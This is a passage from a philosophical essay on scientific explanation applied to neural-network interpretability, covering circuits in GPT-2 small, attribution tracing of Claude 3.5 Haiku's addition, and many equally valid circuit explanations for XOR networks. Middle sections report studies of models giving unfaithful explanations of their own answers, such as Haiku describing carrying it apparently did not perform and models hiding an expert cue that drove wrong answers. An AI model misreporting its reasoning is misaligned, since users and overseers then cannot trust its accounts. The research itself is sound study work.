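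A realist can still ask why an explanation is correct, and answer that it matches the text. Lloyd and Anderson say a constructive empiricist should reject this question, just as she rejects the demand to explain why nature has the regularities it does.

### Can we consult the text for a network?

Lloyd and Anderson had ordinary empirical science in mind, where the relevant mechanisms are often hidden. With GPT-2 small, though, anyone can recompute every step and change any number along the way. The complete record of the arithmetic the model performs on one input sentence is something like the lowest level of Railton's text, and we can print it out.

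We can't run every intervention. Suppose we only ablate whole attention heads, so that each of the 144 heads is either on or off. That gives 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years for a single sentence. But we can run any particular intervention that someone names, usually in well under a second. Scientists can therefore produce arbitrary parts of the text about a network's arithmetic on request, which is close to what Railton asked for.

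GPT-2 small helps show how much this damages Lloyd and Anderson's argument. The model's weights have been the same since 2019. No accepted theory listed the Backup Name Mover Heads before Wang and colleagues found them in 2022, but the weights already determined what those heads would do. If being relevant just means being listed by an accepted theory, the heads became relevant only in 2022. That is hard to believe, because the calculation hadn't changed.

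Lloyd and Anderson could correctly answer that nobody in 2021 would have been justified in citing the backup heads, whether or not they believed in ideal texts. But this concerns what a careful researcher should have said then, and it doesn't follow that there was no fact about the backups before anyone looked.

The usual reason for doubting such facts is also weaker here. Van Fraassen's doubts concern things we can't observe, such as electrons. A network's activations are the results of arithmetic that someone with enough patience could do by hand, so we have no more reason to be agnostic about a head's output than about the answer to any other calculation.

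Railton's text is also supposed to include every level of description, not just the arithmetic. The printout doesn't show which parts form a unit or what algorithm they carry out together. It also doesn't show how the weights came to have their values, and OpenAI published GPT-2's weights without its full training text. Some researchers believe that each network has one true internal explanation, but nobody can look it up, and Lloyd and Anderson's argument still applies at that level.

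### Blue chalk on the cue ball

Even with full access to the text, we would need to know which of its contents are relevant to a particular output. Railton says that the text contains all the *relevant* connections, so it can't also define relevance. Salmon's 1984 theory might fill this gap. He argued that to explain an event is to place it in a network of causal processes and interactions. A process is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning that a change made at one point persists without further help. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball. If someone holds a filter over one patch of a wall, a spot of light sweeping across the wall dims at that patch but doesn't stay dim. The baseball is therefore a causal process and the moving spot of light isn't. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and the meeting leaves both changed, as when two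 cars collide.

Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, used an example from pool to show that this theory doesn't pick out the properties that matter to an explanation. A player puts blue chalk on her cue, strikes the cue ball and sinks the eight ball in the corner pocket. The stroke gave the cue ball momentum and left a blue spot on it. The ball carried both across the table, and both count as marks by Salmon's definition. If we trace the processes and interactions that put the eight ball in the pocket, we find the cue, the cue ball, the collision and the eight ball, but we can't tell from the trace that the momentum mattered and the chalk didn't.

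The same problem affects two older counterexamples to Hempel. In one, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on table salt, and the salt then dissolves in water. The spell is irrelevant, and it would still be irrelevant if the person casting it touched the salt with a wand, which is a causal interaction. So we can't explain its irrelevance by the absence of a causal process connecting it to the salt. In the other, a man takes his wife's contraceptive pills and doesn't become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant to that outcome even though they interacted with his body.

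In 1994 Salmon revised his theory to define a causal process as one that transmits a conserved or invariant quantity, such as electric charge. Hitchcock replied that the cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and charge, but only its linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ended up. He also found that the new definition includes some shadows, which the 1984 theory had correctly excluded. When a shadow of constant area moves across an evenly charged metal plate, the shaded part of the plate always contains the same amount of charge, so the shadow counts as a causal process.

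According to Hitchcock, relevance holds between properties of things, whereas Salmon's theory only connects the things themselves. The eight ball would have gone in without the blue spot, and the salt would have dissolved without the spell. Hitchcock concludes that any successful theory of explanation had better make relevance look roughly like this kind of dependence, though he doesn't define relevance that way. He also leaves open the possibility that Salmon could repair his theory by combining causal processes with facts about probabilities.

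Researchers can run into a similar problem when they trace activations through a network. In GPT-2 small, every attention head adds its output to a running total that later parts of the network take as input, so there is a path from each head to the final scores. A diagram of all these paths would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which properties of the activations matter, just as Salmon's trace doesn't show whether the chalk matters.

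### What would happen if we changed one neuron?

Hitchcock recommends an idea from the philosopher James Woodward, who argued in 1979 and 1984 that an explanation must help us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. It should show how the outcome would vary with the conditions it cites. Citing the blue spot fails to explain the pool shot because it wrongly suggests that the player would have missed without blue chalk.

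Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* later gave an account of causation based on interventions. Roughly, a variable X is causally relevant to a variable Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold the other variables fixed at some set of values. If the intervention affects Y, it must do so only through X.

Applied to the tower, the criterion gives the asymmetry that Hempel's account couldn't. If we cut the tower down to 100 feet, the shadow at 30° shrinks to about 173 feet. If we instead leave the tower alone and shine a floodlight on the far end of the shadow until only 173 feet remain, the formula would put the tower at 100 feet, but it is still 175 feet tall. (Cutting down the tower also shortens the shadow, but it isn't a clean intervention on the shadow because it changes the height directly.) The Chevalier's desire meets the criterion too, because if he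 had wanted a shadow of only 200 feet at that angle, he would have built a tower of about 115 feet. So Woodward's criterion supports Salmon about the tower, and it doesn't require an ideal text.

A made-up neuron, N, can show how the criterion works inside a network. N is part of a model that reads sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its activation is 4 if a name occurs twice in the sentence and 0 if not, plus 0.5 if the sentence mentions a store. A later part of the network outputs 1 if N's activation is above 2, and 0 otherwise. The sentence about Mary and John repeats a name and mentions a store, so N's activation is 4.5 and the output is 1. Why is the output 1 rather than 0?

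If we set N to 0, the output becomes 0, so N is relevant. If we remove only the shop's contribution, N falls to 4 and the output stays at 1. In a sentence without a repeated name, the shop raises N from 0 to 0.5, and the output is 0 either way. Like the blue chalk, information about the shop travels from N to the next part of the network, where a trace would detect it, but it makes no difference to this output.

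Now add a second neuron, M, which always has the same activation as N but feeds into nothing. Someone who only recorded activations would find that M predicts the output as well as N does. But setting M to 0 doesn't change the output. M is like a barometer, which predicts a storm without helping to cause it.

It also matters that Woodward's definition holds other variables fixed. Suppose a backup neuron switches on whenever N is off and keeps the output at 1. Setting N to 0 would then not change the output, and we might conclude that N is irrelevant. But if we hold the backup at 0, its value before the intervention, setting N to 0 does change the output. For the same reason, the small drop that Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated the Name Mover Heads did not show that those heads had contributed little.

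A single ablation shows only whether the output changes, while an explanation in Woodward's sense describes the whole pattern of dependence. The output is 1 because N is above 2. It would be misleading to say that the output is 1 because N is exactly 4.5, since setting N to 3 also leaves it at 1. Someone who knows the threshold can predict the output for any value of N, including values that never occur in ordinary text.

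Interest still affects which question we ask. One person may ask about this output and another about some later part that responds only when N is above 4.2, in which case the shop would matter. But once they have settled the output and the contrast, we can run the calculation to see whether the shop makes a difference. The answer doesn't depend on who is asking, what they hope to do with it, or an accepted theory of language models.

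However, Woodward's test applies to variables that someone has already chosen. We could describe the made-up layer from earlier by its two neurons or by their sum and difference. The test gives correct results under each description, but it is no basis for choosing between them.

### Letting the question choose

Woodward's approach has become a common starting point for writing about explanations of AI. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), for instance, uses this kind of approach, also called a manipulationist account of causation, in a taxonomy that separates mechanistic explanations from social ones and particular explanations from general ones. But not every good explanation of a network seems to be causal. GPT-2 small turns its scores into probabilities by making each score positive and dividing it by the total. The probabilities add up to 1 for every sentence, and no intervention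 on any head will change this. The reason is mathematical, since positive numbers divided by their total always add up to 1.

If there are several kinds of relevance, something has to determine which kind a question calls for, and van Fraassen's answer was the context. In *Accommodating Explanatory Pluralism*, the philosopher Christopher Pincock (2018) accepts several relevance relations but holds that the content of the question, rather than the audience, selects among them.

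On a view like this, the content of a question determines what kind of answer it needs. "Why do the probabilities always add up to 1?" needs a mathematical answer, and an engineer's interest in attention heads doesn't make them relevant to it. "Why did 'Mary' score above 'John' in this sentence?" is about a particular result of a particular calculation, so it needs a causal answer, whether an engineer, an auditor or a user asks it. When the same words can call for two kinds of answer, people are using them to ask two different questions. For example, "Why does the blood circulate?" can be about what makes the blood move or about what its movement does for the body.

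A critic might say that this only moves R into the content of the question. If that content can include the kind of answer sought, the astrologer can specify astral influence and ask why, astrologically speaking, Kennedy died on 22 November. To rule this out, Pincock has to restrict questions to a limited set of genuine relevance relations, and something has to determine which relations belong in it. Pincock raises a similar dilemma. If the different kinds of explanation have nothing in common, it is unclear why they all count as explanations. If they do have something in common, an account of that common feature looks like the real theory of explanation, and there may be only one kind after all.

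The second half of the dilemma seems easier to accept. Perhaps the genuine relations all identify something the outcome depends on, whether causally or mathematically. Astral influence then wouldn't qualify, because the date of Kennedy's death doesn't depend on the stars at his birth. Nor would Kitcher's relation with one member, since listing a pair of facts doesn't make either depend on the other. This common feature is thin enough to leave room for real differences between kinds of explanation.

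Another worry is that a question's content may not be enough to select one explanation. Philosophers who follow Woodward hold that context only influences which question people ask, and that a fully specified question has one correct explanation. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, thinks this is too strict. One of his cases, which he takes from Marc Lange, is Archimedes' principle, the law that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. Hydrodynamics explains the principle by the difference in pressure between the object's lower and upper surfaces. In that explanation, the weight of the displaced fluid appears only as a product of density, volume and the acceleration due to gravity. The principle also follows from the conservation of energy. As the object rises, an equal volume of fluid sinks, and the weight of that fluid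 enters the derivation as a single quantity from the start.

Both explanations are sound physics and answer the question of why the principle holds. Lange thinks the second is enough to make the weight of the displaced fluid explanatory wherever people apply the principle. Wayne argues that physical theory alone doesn't settle such cases. On his view, communities that share the same theories and models can legitimately have different standards of explanation because they give different priority to goals such as prediction, intervention and accurate representation.

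Wayne rejects van Fraassen's version because it puts no limits on the relevance relation R. One account of Archimedes' principle can be good without the other being false. Neural networks could well have similar pairs of explanations, one more convenient for predicting outputs and the other for making repairs. People might then reasonably use their goals to decide which one they prefer, or even which one they call an explanation, as long as both correctly describe what depends on what.

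Two accounts of why the model predicted "Mary" rather than "John" may instead differ over which heads made the difference. Researchers can't settle this by saying that the accounts were written for different audiences, because both accounts answer the same question, and it calls for the same causal relation. If the accounts predict different results for some intervention, we can run it and find out which is wrong. If they predict the same result for every intervention anyone can think of but still describe different algorithms, researchers can't use Pincock's rule to choose between them and will need some other reason to prefer one.

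## An addition sum: the explanation people accept and the computation performed

Experiments sometimes favour one account of a network while most people who ask would prefer another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Most people learn this method at school, and the arithmetic is right. But when the researchers traced the computation behind "95", they found parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum.

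An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it matches the computation it describes. The schoolbook answer is plausible, but whether it is unfaithful depends on how much we can trust the tracing.

### Tracing 36 + 59

Besides attention heads, a language model contains MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each position in the text. Their neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for these layers to reproduce their output, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. These units are features in the earlier sense, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an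 average token. To label the addition features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

For a single prompt, they add a correction wherever the substitute departs from the original, and they hold the attention patterns at the values the original model used. Features then affect each other linearly. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

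A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph. The researchers remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path handles last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in an addition table and promotes totals ending in 5. Other paths handle size by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out the right one. Here, 92 is closer to 95 than to 85. This method doesn't need to carry anything, because the estimate already includes roughly what the ones contribute.

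The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. When they suppressed the feature for the 6, Haiku output 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. When they suppressed the feature for the 9, it output 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 feature was also active outside sums. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, it helped Haiku predict the publication year, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

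These results don't rule out carrying. Since 9 and 9 make 18, someone who carried would also get 98 and 1998. The researchers provided a better test by suppressing the 6-and-9 feature without replacing it. If Haiku carried, it would lose the carry along with the sum of the ones. The tens would still contribute 80, but the ones could contribute anything from 0 to 18, so the answers could spread from 80 to 98. They actually spread over a range of only about 5, as we would expect if a separate path still supplied a fairly good estimate of the whole sum.

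The researchers describe the method's serious limits at length. The substitute's reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. When they ran the substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The corrections make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but they don't guarantee that the mechanisms match. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs don't explain why attention goes where it does. Some intervention results on internal features are guaranteed in advance because the procedure holds earlier values fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of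 the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

The evidence that Haiku has separate paths for last digit and size is fairly strong, because suppressing parts of them changed its answers roughly as expected. The evidence that it does no carrying is weaker, because a carry could be hidden in the part of the computation that the substitute failed to capture.

### Looking for the carry in other models

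A model that adds by the schoolbook method should contain something that does the job of the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found evidence for this in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a value off a model's activations. The probes could read off carries, sums and individual digits, in an orderly sequence from layer to layer.

However, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The digits in the question determine the carry, so a classifier can learn to recover it from activations that contain those digits. A system that added by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit could pass the same test.

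*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested the schoolbook method more directly, by interchange. Suppose we take the carry from 36 + 59 and put it into 32 + 54, which has none. If the model uses a carry and we have found where the model stores it, the answer should change from 86 to 96. In a Llama model, the test at first seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers, at the last token. But every pair in those trials matched a sum that had a carry with one that didn't. When the researchers used random pairs instead, in which the output was unrelated to the carry, the test failed completely. They may have found something that was only correlated with the carry in the first set of pairs.

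*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a similar result for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose intermediate training stages are public. Probes recovered the carries about equally well at an early and a late stage. Dalton then chose pairs of sums in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer for 1 of 64 pairs at the early stage and 8 of 64 at the late one. Plain activation patching produced it for none of the pairs at either stage. Dalton doesn't conclude that the model has no carry, because the experiment may have intervened in the wrong place, or the model may spread the carry over many parts.

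According to Dalton, no earlier work had found a representation that could change an answer's digits correctly, update the carry and leave the rest unchanged. In a closely related earlier test, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) changes the units digit in a way that should produce a carry, then checks whether the answer keeps the old tens digit (572, for example) or includes the carry (582). It treats the results as further evidence that separate circuits handle different digit positions.

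Models also have other ways to add without carrying. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle of period 5, the sum 14 looks the same as 4, 9 or 19, and the model needs the circle of period 20 to tell them apart. For 36 + 59, the circle of period 10 would give 5, the circle of period 20 would give 15, and the circle of period 100 would give 95. The model is not Haiku and the units are neurons instead of features, but here too several partial results together narrow down the answer.

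### Explaining an answer after giving it

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku described a method it had not used because it learned to add and to explain addition in two different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make the right next token more likely. Neither way of learning forces the explanation to match the method.

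Haiku had to answer in one word, so anything it wrote about carrying came too late to affect the 95. If a model writes out its working first, the written carry can become part of the computation, because the model reads its own text as it continues. "I carried the 1" might well be a true report in that case. Dalton gave the reasoning that Olmo wrote at each of three stages of training to the model at the other stages. Reasoning from the last stage led to more correct answers at every stage. Dalton also blocked the model's attention to one passage at a time, and found that passages applying a carry influenced later text more at the second and third stages than at the first.

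*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a controlled test of explanations given after the answer, using multiple-choice questions instead of sums. Each of the 2,116 questions came with a sentence saying that an expert in the field had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Without that sentence, three models chose the option about 22% of the time. Adding it raised the rate by 63.8 to 68.3 percentage points, so the sentence was a major cause of their answers. But in their explanations, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

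Eftekharizadeh points out that the models' explanations could still be connected with the real cause, because a model might draw on the expert's opinion while writing its explanation and still not mention it. Intervening on the model is the obvious way to test this, but it is difficult. In one model, changing activations along a direction that tracked the expert's choice had a large effect on the explanation. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels had 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect was unrelated to the expert's supposed opinion.

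*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) separates these issues. Its conditions for a genuine report of an internal state include accuracy, meaning that the report describes the state correctly, and grounding, meaning that the report would change if the state did. If a model did carry digits, but described carrying only because textbooks do, its report would be accurate but not grounded. Haiku's schoolbook answer is inaccurate if the tracing is right, and we can tell this without knowing where the answer came from. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could make models describe their internal mechanisms faithfully instead of giving explanations that are merely plausible.

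### What the audience asked for

An audience-relative account of explanation would accept the schoolbook answer only if it lets the audience decide what is true as well as what is relevant.

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, turn van Fraassen's theory into a way of designing explanation software. The user, perhaps with help from psychologists and other specialists, specifies the relevance relation R. For example, a chemist whose network classifies molecules might want every explanation to pick out part of the molecule. The designer must then write a program that takes the network and an input and explains the output in the form R requires, or show that this is impossible. Naik and Turán mention the objection that van Fraassen doesn't specify what counts as a relevance relation, but they still leave the choice to the user. They say that R need not be logical or causal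 and that "no notion of truth is involved".

They do require an explanation to be an accurate proxy for the particular case, but it can be a proxy for either the model or the world. Suppose a schoolteacher wants an explanation made up of steps a ten-year-old could check. Carrying the one meets that requirement and gives the same output as Haiku for 36 + 59. It is also accurate about the world, because the arithmetic is correct. It fails only if "accurate" covers the steps inside the model, and this scheme lets the user decide whether it does.

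Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, are stricter. They too think that different audiences need different explanations. Someone debugging a model wants more detail than someone deciding whether to trust one prediction. But they hold that an explanation can be trustworthy only if it reflects the relevant processes behind the prediction. They borrow from the researcher Anders Søgaard the idea that a good explanation minimises a weighted sum of two things, which we can write as

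D + λS

where D is how far the explanation departs from the model, S is its size, and λ is how much the audience cares about brevity.

Wanting a simple explanation (a high λ) doesn't justify the schoolbook answer, because a true answer could be just as short: "I worked out the last digit and the rough size separately, and 95 fits both." That leaves out nearly everything about the features and their connections, but it doesn't include a step that never took place. The two answers differ in D only if D measures agreement about the internal process. If D compares outputs alone, they tie on this sum, and an audience can pick whichever it prefers. So the account doesn't become arbitrary just because an audience sets λ, though it may if the audience also chooses what D measures.

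Schuster and Boge admit that we usually have no independent standard for checking an explanation. They propose checking whether one method gives consistent explanations in comparable cases, and then whether different methods agree, though they warn that every method could agree on the same wrong explanation. For example, if we asked Haiku about a hundred other sums, it would probably describe carrying every time, and other models probably would too, because they all learned from similar textbooks. Acceptance by human readers is also weak evidence, because a model that learned to explain by imitating people will tend to produce explanations they find familiar, whatever it computed.

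A reader who believed the schoolbook answer could also draw the wrong conclusions about other sums. Carrying works the same way in every column, so a system that does it reliably for two digits has most of what it needs for six. Combining an estimate with a last digit is harder to extend, because the estimate must still be within 5 of the total. For a total near a million, that means accuracy to about five parts in a million. Haiku may have some other way of adding long numbers, but the reader would have no reason to suspect that it needed one.

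### Why 95 is the right sum

In van Fraassen's theory, a direct answer is true only if the reason it cites is true. The schoolbook answer, "because Haiku carried the 1", is therefore false if Haiku didn't carry the 1, whatever relevance relation R the audience chooses.

However, we can easily make the answer true by dropping the claim about Haiku and saying that the model output 95 because 6 and 9 make 15, and 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9. Every statement after "because" is now a truth of arithmetic. If R is the relation between a proof and its result, this is a true answer under the theory to the question of why Haiku output 95, even though it contains no information about how Haiku did so. To exclude it as an account of the computation, we have to require that the "because" is true as well, meaning that the output depended on the steps it cites. We couldn't use that requirement to choose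 between two accounts that passed all the same causal tests, but it does rule out the schoolbook answer here, provided the tracing is right.

The rewritten answer is still a perfectly good explanation of something else. It shows why 95 is the right sum:

36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95

Pincock would say that this question needs a mathematical answer, whereas "How did you get that?" normally needs a causal one. People don't always distinguish the two questions. A teacher who asks a pupil how she got 95 may only want her to show that it is correct. Haiku's reply would be enough for that if it weren't phrased as a report of what the model had done.

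In one sense, the arithmetic even explains the output. Haiku adds small numbers reliably, so one reason it output 95 instead of 94 is that 95 is the sum. But this explanation doesn't depend on carrying, because any other proof that 36 + 59 = 95 would work as well. For example, moving 1 from the 36 to the 59 gives 35 + 60 = 95, with nothing to carry.

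## A network that computes XOR: many explanations that pass the same tests

If the tracing is right, Haiku's schoolbook account of its addition fails because it describes steps that never took place. Causal tests can rule out an account like this, but several accounts might pass every test and still conflict. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to ask whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a given behaviour.

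To answer this, they needed networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation, so they trained some to compute XOR. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one is 1, and 0 otherwise. We can build it from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, "A or B, and not both" gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, and so does "not (both or neither)". A mechanistic account of an XOR network has to identify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

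### Trying every candidate

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched it in two ways, matching the two ways researchers usually work.

The strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" is to find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for "Mary" and "John". Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and ran each as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections deleted. They called a circuit perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each perfect circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they split its range of activations in two, labeled the upper part 1 and the lower part 0, and looked for a logic gate that would produce those values from the neurons feeding into it. An interpretation passes if it is consistent,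 meaning that its gates always give the values assigned to the activations.

The "what-then-where" strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried every way of assigning groups of neurons to each algorithm's intermediate steps. They scored each assignment, or mapping, by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output after a step's value is swapped between inputs in both. A mapping is perfect if the outputs agree after every swap. To avoid counting variants of one mapping, they kept only the mappings that were minimal under set inclusion.

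In this network of seven neurons, counting the output, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations that passed the tests. The algorithm search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each of the two algorithms.

Different audiences can't account for this. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations can coexist when they serve different goals or simplify in different ways, so they held both fixed. They call two explanations incompatible if the two share a goal and a simplification strategy but describe different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic might be that the network outputs 1 for the inputs 0 and 1, with an output of 0 as the alternative. The test that a relevant answer has to pass is also fixed. In the "Mary" and "John" example,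 the engineer and the auditor gave different answers because they wanted different kinds of fact, but here all the answers are for the same engineer.

### Does the network look for a match or a difference?

Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of its circuits uses two neurons in each hidden layer and has 24 interpretations. We can check two of these by hand. Let P and Q be the neurons in the first hidden layer, and R and S those in the second.

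The two interpretations agree on three of the neurons. P is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and Q is 1 only when both inputs are 0. R computes "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is 1 and Q is 0. That happens exactly when the inputs differ, so R is 1 when they match.

The two accounts differ on what S computes and on the final step. On the matching account, S computes "P or Q", but the output reverses R and does not depend on S. On the difference account, S computes "P and not Q", and the output copies S and does not depend on R.

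| Inputs | P | Q | R | S, matching account | S, difference account | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping each value in the R column gives the output, and so does copying the last S column. The network can therefore be explained as checking whether its inputs match and negating the result, or as detecting a difference directly and passing that on.

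S can fit both descriptions because its activation has three levels. It is below 0.777 when both inputs are 1, between 0.777 and 0.987 when both are 0, and above 0.987 when the inputs differ. A logic-gate interpretation has to turn these three levels into two. A threshold at 0.777 gives the matching account, and a threshold at 0.987 gives the difference account. Someone who allowed variables with three values could describe S without choosing between the accounts.

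We could distinguish these accounts by intervening on the network. Suppose we give it the inputs 0 and 0, and set S to the value it takes when the inputs differ. On the matching account the output should stay at 0, and on the difference account it should change to 1. The consistency test only compares an account with the activations that occur without intervention, which is more than behavioural faithfulness requires but less than causal faithfulness does. The output neuron receives connections from both R and S, so the experiment might also show that neither account is quite right.

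Some of the other interpretations hardly differ. For instance, one of the 24 is the same as the matching account except that S copies P. "P" and "P or Q" differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, and no pair of inputs produces that combination. The figure of 45,543 therefore overstates the problem for anyone who insists on causal tests.

The results of the algorithm search are harder to dismiss, because those mappings did pass interventions. For the network with the 24 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR that a network of its depth could implement. Only four passed, with 12 mappings between them. The four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in whether they name a step or its negation, like "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". If we count each pair as one formula, six mappings remain. (Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent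 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general rule for when interpretations are equivalent.)

Two of the six mappings are for the algorithm "A or B, and not both". In both mappings, the "both" step is in the same neuron, but "A or B" is in the first neuron of the first hidden layer in one and the third in the other. Perhaps the network computes "A or B" twice. Both mappings would then be correct, but it would be wrong to say that the step happens in only one place. IIA is measured by changing one step of the algorithm at a time and checking only the final output, so an account that leaves out the second copy can still get a perfect score.

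The other four mappings belong to a longer formula, which computes XOR and then combines the result with "A or B", a step that doesn't change the output. We can't tell from a perfect IIA whether the network takes this extra step, though that looks like a real question about its computation.

This is still far from trivialisation. If any relation could count as relevance, all 56 formulas would explain the network equally well, but the interventions ruled out 52 of them and left four.

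### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

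Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of three neurons to compute between one and six logic gates at once, with a separate output for each. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, then did not change significantly. They had expected a fall, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many tasks with the same neurons. But language models also have far more neurons, and nobody knows which effect is stronger at that scale.

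They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST images. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 128 neurons, three layers of three neurons and a single output. They couldn't search the whole network exhaustively, so they searched only the small layers at the end, using the values that the larger layers passed on for real images. They found 3,209 valid circuits. If the first part of the network contains a valid circuit, it can connect to any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209. A network can therefore still have many valid circuits when it is trained on handwritten digits and its early layers are wide. But the researchers chose to make the final layers narrow, and they counted only circuits, not mappings that passed interventions.

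### Different parts, same answer

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two rival circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The method finds one set of connections that performs the task, then looks for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two sets, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. With everything else set to zero, each set scored the right name above the wrong one in every case.

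Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms support the task side by side during normal operation, unlike the Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones. Another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed A and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though what remained included 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections and B had a perfect score when it ran alone. Either the 96 connections B shares with A matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with what B can do by itself. Either way, B's success in isolation is weak evidence about what it contributes in the intact model.

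Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a word it has seen earlier, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one group could also replace those from another. Makou, Niu and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm picked different samples from one redundant mechanism.

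So a low overlap doesn't show that two circuits are rival explanations, and the overlap can depend on how it is measured. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two models trained to predict steps in proofs. The two sets overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

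Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied smaller groups of neurons and could test every subset of them. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could also produce it. He used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer of Simba's father. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

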